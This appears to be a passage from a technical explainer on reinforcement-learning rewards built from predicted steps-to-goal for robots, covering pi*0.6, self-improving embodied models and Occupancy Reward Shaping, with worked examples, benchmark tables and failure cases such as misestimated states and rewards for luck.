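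Their reward also makes the agent look further ahead than it would with a one-step score. From cell 5, walking left passes through states with distances 8.8, 5.4 and 0, for an undiscounted penalty of 14.2. The shortcut passes through states with distances 9.6 and 0, for a smaller penalty of 9.6, so the agent would find the shortcut in the first round.

### Robots that practise against their own predictions

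Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, applied the idea to robots controlled by a vision-language model with three billion parameters. They first trained the model on human demonstrations to do two things: imitate the actions and predict how many steps remained until the goal. The robots then practised alone, with the reward

r = d̂(before) − d̂(after)

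A frozen copy of the model supplied the predictions. An episode counted as a success when the predicted distance fell below a small threshold.

This reward has no penalty per step, so without discounting, every successful run from the same start would have the same return, however long it took. Ghasemipour and colleagues used γ = 0.9, which makes early progress worth more. For a run that ends at the goal, the return is the starting distance d̂(s₀) minus (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of the distances at all later states. The starting distance does not depend on what the agent does, and the rest, including the minus sign, is 0.1 times the discounted return under the reward from Dynamical Distance Learning. The two rewards therefore rank successful runs from a given start in the same order when γ is the same.

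Training with a learned reward can improve on poor demonstrations. In one small navigation task, the demonstrator visited five unnecessary waypoints before heading to the target. Imitation learning reproduced the detours, while practice with the learned reward quickly brought the agent close to the shortest route.

The predictions also reflected details that would be hard to write into a reward by hand. In a simulated task, one arm holds a socket and the other inserts a peg. The predicted number of steps rose when the robot dropped the peg, and stayed high when the robot picked it up again at an angle that would not fit the socket. When the robot dropped the peg a second time, the prediction fell, because the robot could now pick it up properly.

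On a simulated task of pushing blocks around a table, practice that added 10 per cent to the robot time raised the success rate from 45 to 75 per cent, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60 per cent. On physical robots, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from about 63 to 88 per cent, with one person watching three or four robots.

### How π∗0.6 computes its reward

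Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a closely related signal to train π∗0.6, a vision-language-action model, for longer tasks. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the training method Recap. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The reward at step t of an episode that ends at step T is:

- 0 if t = T and the attempt succeeded;
- −C_fail if t = T and the attempt failed, where C_fail is a large constant;
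- −1 at every other step.

Returns are not discounted, so the return from any moment in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A failed attempt gets a large negative return. Because tasks differ in length, Amin and colleagues divide each task's values by its longest episode length, which puts them between −1 and 0.

A separate network with 670 million parameters predicts these values from camera images and the instruction. It outputs a probability for each of 201 value bins, and the value estimate is the average over the bins. The network is trained on the full returns of recorded attempts, without bootstrapping, so the estimate reflects the behavior of the people and policies that produced the data. Amin and colleagues chose full returns because they were simple and reliable, but acknowledge that a Q-function could in principle do better.

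Physical Intelligence (2025), in its announcement of *π∗0.6*, illustrates credit assignment with an espresso machine. A robot that grips the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle may later struggle to insert it. A good value estimate should fall at the bad grip, where the robot made the mistake, instead of at the failed insertion.

### Telling the policy which actions were good

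During training on a specific task, Amin and colleagues use the advantage formula with N = 50, so it compares value estimates 50 steps apart. If the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, the policy's input includes the text "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate every recorded action, good or bad, given its label. When the robot works on its own, the label is always positive.

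With a threshold of 0, going right is the only positive action in cell 6 in the random agent's corridor data. A policy conditioned on positive actions would always go right there. The choice of threshold matters because the same threshold applies in every state. With a threshold of 10, going right would be positive only in cells 5 to 8, and the policy would have no positive examples in the first five cells.

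They set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's own data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they raised it until only about 10 per cent did. They also left out the label 30 per cent of the time, so that the policy could act without one. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the label, but strong exaggeration can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

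Human corrections always get a positive label. A person can take over when the robot makes a mistake and show it how to recover. These corrections also expose the policy to solutions it might not find by itself.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

Amin and colleagues tested the robot on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making a double espresso. They compared the final policy with one given the same pre-training and further training on demonstrations, but no practice data. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for espresso and for the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt. The success rate exceeded 90 per cent on espresso and on T-shirts and shorts, and was about 90 per cent for the main stages of box assembly. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

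The T-shirt task used no human corrections. Over two rounds of 300 attempts each, successes per hour rose by 50 per cent. The first round brought the success rate above 90 per cent, and the second mainly made the robot faster. For box assembly, each round included 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

Another test targeted a single fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

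Two other ways of using the same data did much worse on T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with high scores more strongly, succeeded fairly often but was slow. A version of PPO was stable only when each update was limited to a very small change in the policy, and it also performed poorly. The comparison with weighted regression is not fully controlled, because the regression policy started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels.

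The conference version by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) adds a test that trains only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's autonomous attempts. Results on T-shirts and shorts were worse, so the scored attempts did contribute. The paper also reports that a training round takes about 200 hours on one H100 processor on average.

These comparisons show that labels are a good way to use the estimate. None of them replaces the step-count value with a simpler signal, such as whether the whole attempt succeeded, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from predicting the remaining time.

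### Rewards from predicted future states

Occupancy Reward Shaping (ORS), the method of Venugopal and colleagues, does not predict a number of steps. It learns from a fixed dataset which states tend to follow each action, and rewards actions whose future states lie close to the goal. A state k steps ahead gets the weight (1 − γ)γ^(k−1), so at γ = 0.99 the model looks 100 steps ahead on average. In its exact form, the reward is

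r(s, a, g) = −(average squared straight-line distance from the future states to g)

Looking ahead can correct for walls. Suppose the recorded agent in the U-shaped corridor always walks to cell 9 and stays there. At γ = 0.99, the reward in cell 0 is −0.619 for going right and −0.623 for pressing left once and then walking. The reward for going right rises at every later step, reaching −0.30 in cell 4 and 0 in cell 8. At γ = 0.9, the model gives too little weight to the end of the walk, so left has the higher reward in cell 0, at −4.2 compared with −4.5 for right.

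The model is a flow-matching network, which learns to turn random noise into samples of future states. To get a reward without drawing many samples, Venugopal and colleagues measure how much the network's motion differs from a straight path from the noise to the goal. Up to a constant factor, this error is an upper bound on the average squared distance. A second network learns to predict the error for any state, action and goal.

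Despite its name, the method is not potential-based shaping, because its reward replaces the step penalty. Its guarantee that the best policy stays the same therefore rests on separate assumptions:

- every action has one fixed result;
- the goal is reachable along a shortest path;
- states more steps from the goal are also farther away in a straight line;
- if one state is closer to the goal than another, the recorded policy's next step keeps them in that order or makes them equally close.

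The third assumption fails in the U-shaped corridor and in most mazes. The fourth is so strict that even an agent that always walks right violates it when the goal is cell 5, because the agent steps onto the goal from cell 4 and off it from cell 5. The proof also uses the exact squared distance, while training uses the bound. The evidence that ORS works in mazes is therefore experimental.

Venugopal and colleagues tested it on 13 tasks from OGBench. These are some of the success rates in per cent, where "step penalty" is the same learning algorithm without the new reward, and Go-Fresh is an earlier method that computes rewards from distances in a graph:

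| Task | Step penalty | n-step jumps | HIQL | Go-Fresh | ORS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 34 | 90 | 91 | 88 | 88 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 26 | 72 | 30 | 56 |
| Ant, large maze, exploratory data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 22 |
| Three cubes | 7 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 37 |
| Puzzle, 16 buttons | 26 | 85 | 7 | 74 | 70 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons, noisy data | 18 | 15 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| Drawer, window, locks and cube | 51 | 42 | 38 | 56 | 80 |
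| Average of all 13 tasks | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 35.8 | 44.2 |

ORS's average is 2.2 times that of the step penalty. ORS was not the best method on every task, but it did reasonably well on both mazes and object handling, while most of the other methods did well on only one of these. Rewards based on the agent's current straight-line distance did worse than the step penalty, so predicting future states is essential. When noise was low in the simulation described earlier, ORS rewards also put about a tenth as many neighbouring states in the wrong order.

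The results depend heavily on tuning. One setting of the learning algorithm controls how optimistically it estimates values. Raising this setting from 0.6 to 0.9 cut the success rate in the giant ant maze from 56 to 1 per cent, but increased the success rate with three cubes from 4 to 37 per cent. Venugopal and colleagues also expect ORS to help little on tasks like a long combination lock, where almost every state leads to futures equally far from success.

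They also applied ORS to a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. The agent controlled heating power, torque and gas injection to keep the plasma's pressure, rotation or density at a target. The training data came from the DIII-D tokamak, but the tests ran on a learned model of the plasma because the researchers could not get time on the reactor. ORS had the best average score for pressure and rotation and nearly the best for density, although only the lead on rotation was clear. The researchers did not compare ORS with the same algorithm using a step penalty, so the results do not show how much the new reward helped.

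### When the estimate is wrong

A network's predictions can be very wrong in states that its training data do not cover. Suppose cell 3 has a door to a closet that no recorded run entered. The closet is 7 steps from the goal, but the network predicts 1. Entering it should score 6 − 7 − 1 = −2, but it scores 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, more than any correct action can score with exact distances.

If the agent comes back out, that step scores 1 − 6 − 1 = −6. The round trip scores −2, the penalty for the two wasted steps, so the agent gains nothing by going in and out. But if the episode ends in the closet, the false gain remains. A method that labels each action separately would also mark the entry as good, even if the agent later left.

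The error is more serious when the same estimate is used to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Under Ghasemipour and colleagues' success test with a threshold of one step, the episode would end in the closet and count as a success. The reward model stays frozen during practice, so the error would not be corrected. In π∗0.6, a person would mark the attempt as a failure, and the value network would be trained on that result before the next round. Dynamical Distance Learning also keeps updating its distances as the policy changes. Both corrections take effect only after the agent has practiced the mistake for some time.

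The quality of the reward model matters. In one experiment, Ghasemipour and colleagues started every robot from the same policy and varied only the reward model. The model that had learned from images and text together gave the best results. One whose vision and language parts had learned separately did worse, even with four times as many demonstrations. One without pre-training gave erratic results and hardly helped when demonstrations were scarce.

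With good pre-training, the predictions can also work in situations the demonstrations did not cover. Robots that had only pushed blocks practised pushing a toy banana, which tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised the success rate from 63 to 85 per cent. The predictions are still limited by what the cameras show. In the peg task, the images did not show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a bonus for actual success.

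Testing a reward model before robots practise with it could catch some of these errors. *SRPO* (2026) describes a benchmark for progress rewards with 700 successful and 300 failed robot runs. In all the successful runs, the robot makes steady progress, without dropping an object and having to retrieve it. A model that only counted elapsed time would look accurate on those runs, so the failed runs are needed to test whether a model detects mistakes.

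### When the score rewards luck

An action can also get a good score by chance, even if the value estimate is exactly right. For example, the catapult in cell 0 throws the agent to cell 9 one time in four and otherwise breaks the agent. If the recorded agent uses the catapult half the time and otherwise walks straight to the goal, and a broken agent gets a return of −100, the average return from cell 0 is about −42. Walking returns −9 and scores 33. A successful throw returns −1 and scores 41, although the catapult scores −33 on average because a failed throw scores −58.

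With a threshold of 0, every walk and every successful throw gets a positive label. A policy that imitates the positive examples would use the catapult 20 per cent of the time, down from 50 per cent. Another round would reduce this to about 6 per cent. But if the threshold is high enough that only the top eighth of the examples are positive, those examples are all successful throws, and the policy would always use the catapult.

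The theory behind advantage labels avoids this because it uses an action's average score, while π∗0.6 estimates each score from a single recorded run. A strict threshold is therefore safest when chance has little effect. Folding a T-shirt may be such a task, and the strict threshold worked there.

### When speed is not what the designer wants

A score based on remaining steps assumes that finishing sooner is better, but it does not necessarily penalise waiting. While an espresso machine fills a cup, the predicted number of remaining steps can fall by one with each step, so waiting scores zero. The robot gains nothing by taking the cup away early if the person judging the attempt would count that as a failure.

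The size of the failure penalty determines how much risk the robot should take to save time. If C_fail is 1,000, a movement that saves 30 steps but adds 2 percentage points to the risk of failure gains roughly 30 − 20 = 10 points. If C_fail is 2,000, the same movement loses roughly 10 points. A designer who cares more about protecting a customer's shirt than about finishing quickly needs the larger penalty.

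The reward also doesn't reflect differences in quality between successful attempts. People judge the laundry on several criteria, but the training signal combines them into one success label. If two folds pass, the faster one gets the higher return, even if the slower one is neater. The designer can make the success test stricter, as Amin and colleagues did with the collar, or add a separate reward for quality, but then the value is no longer just a prediction of the remaining time.
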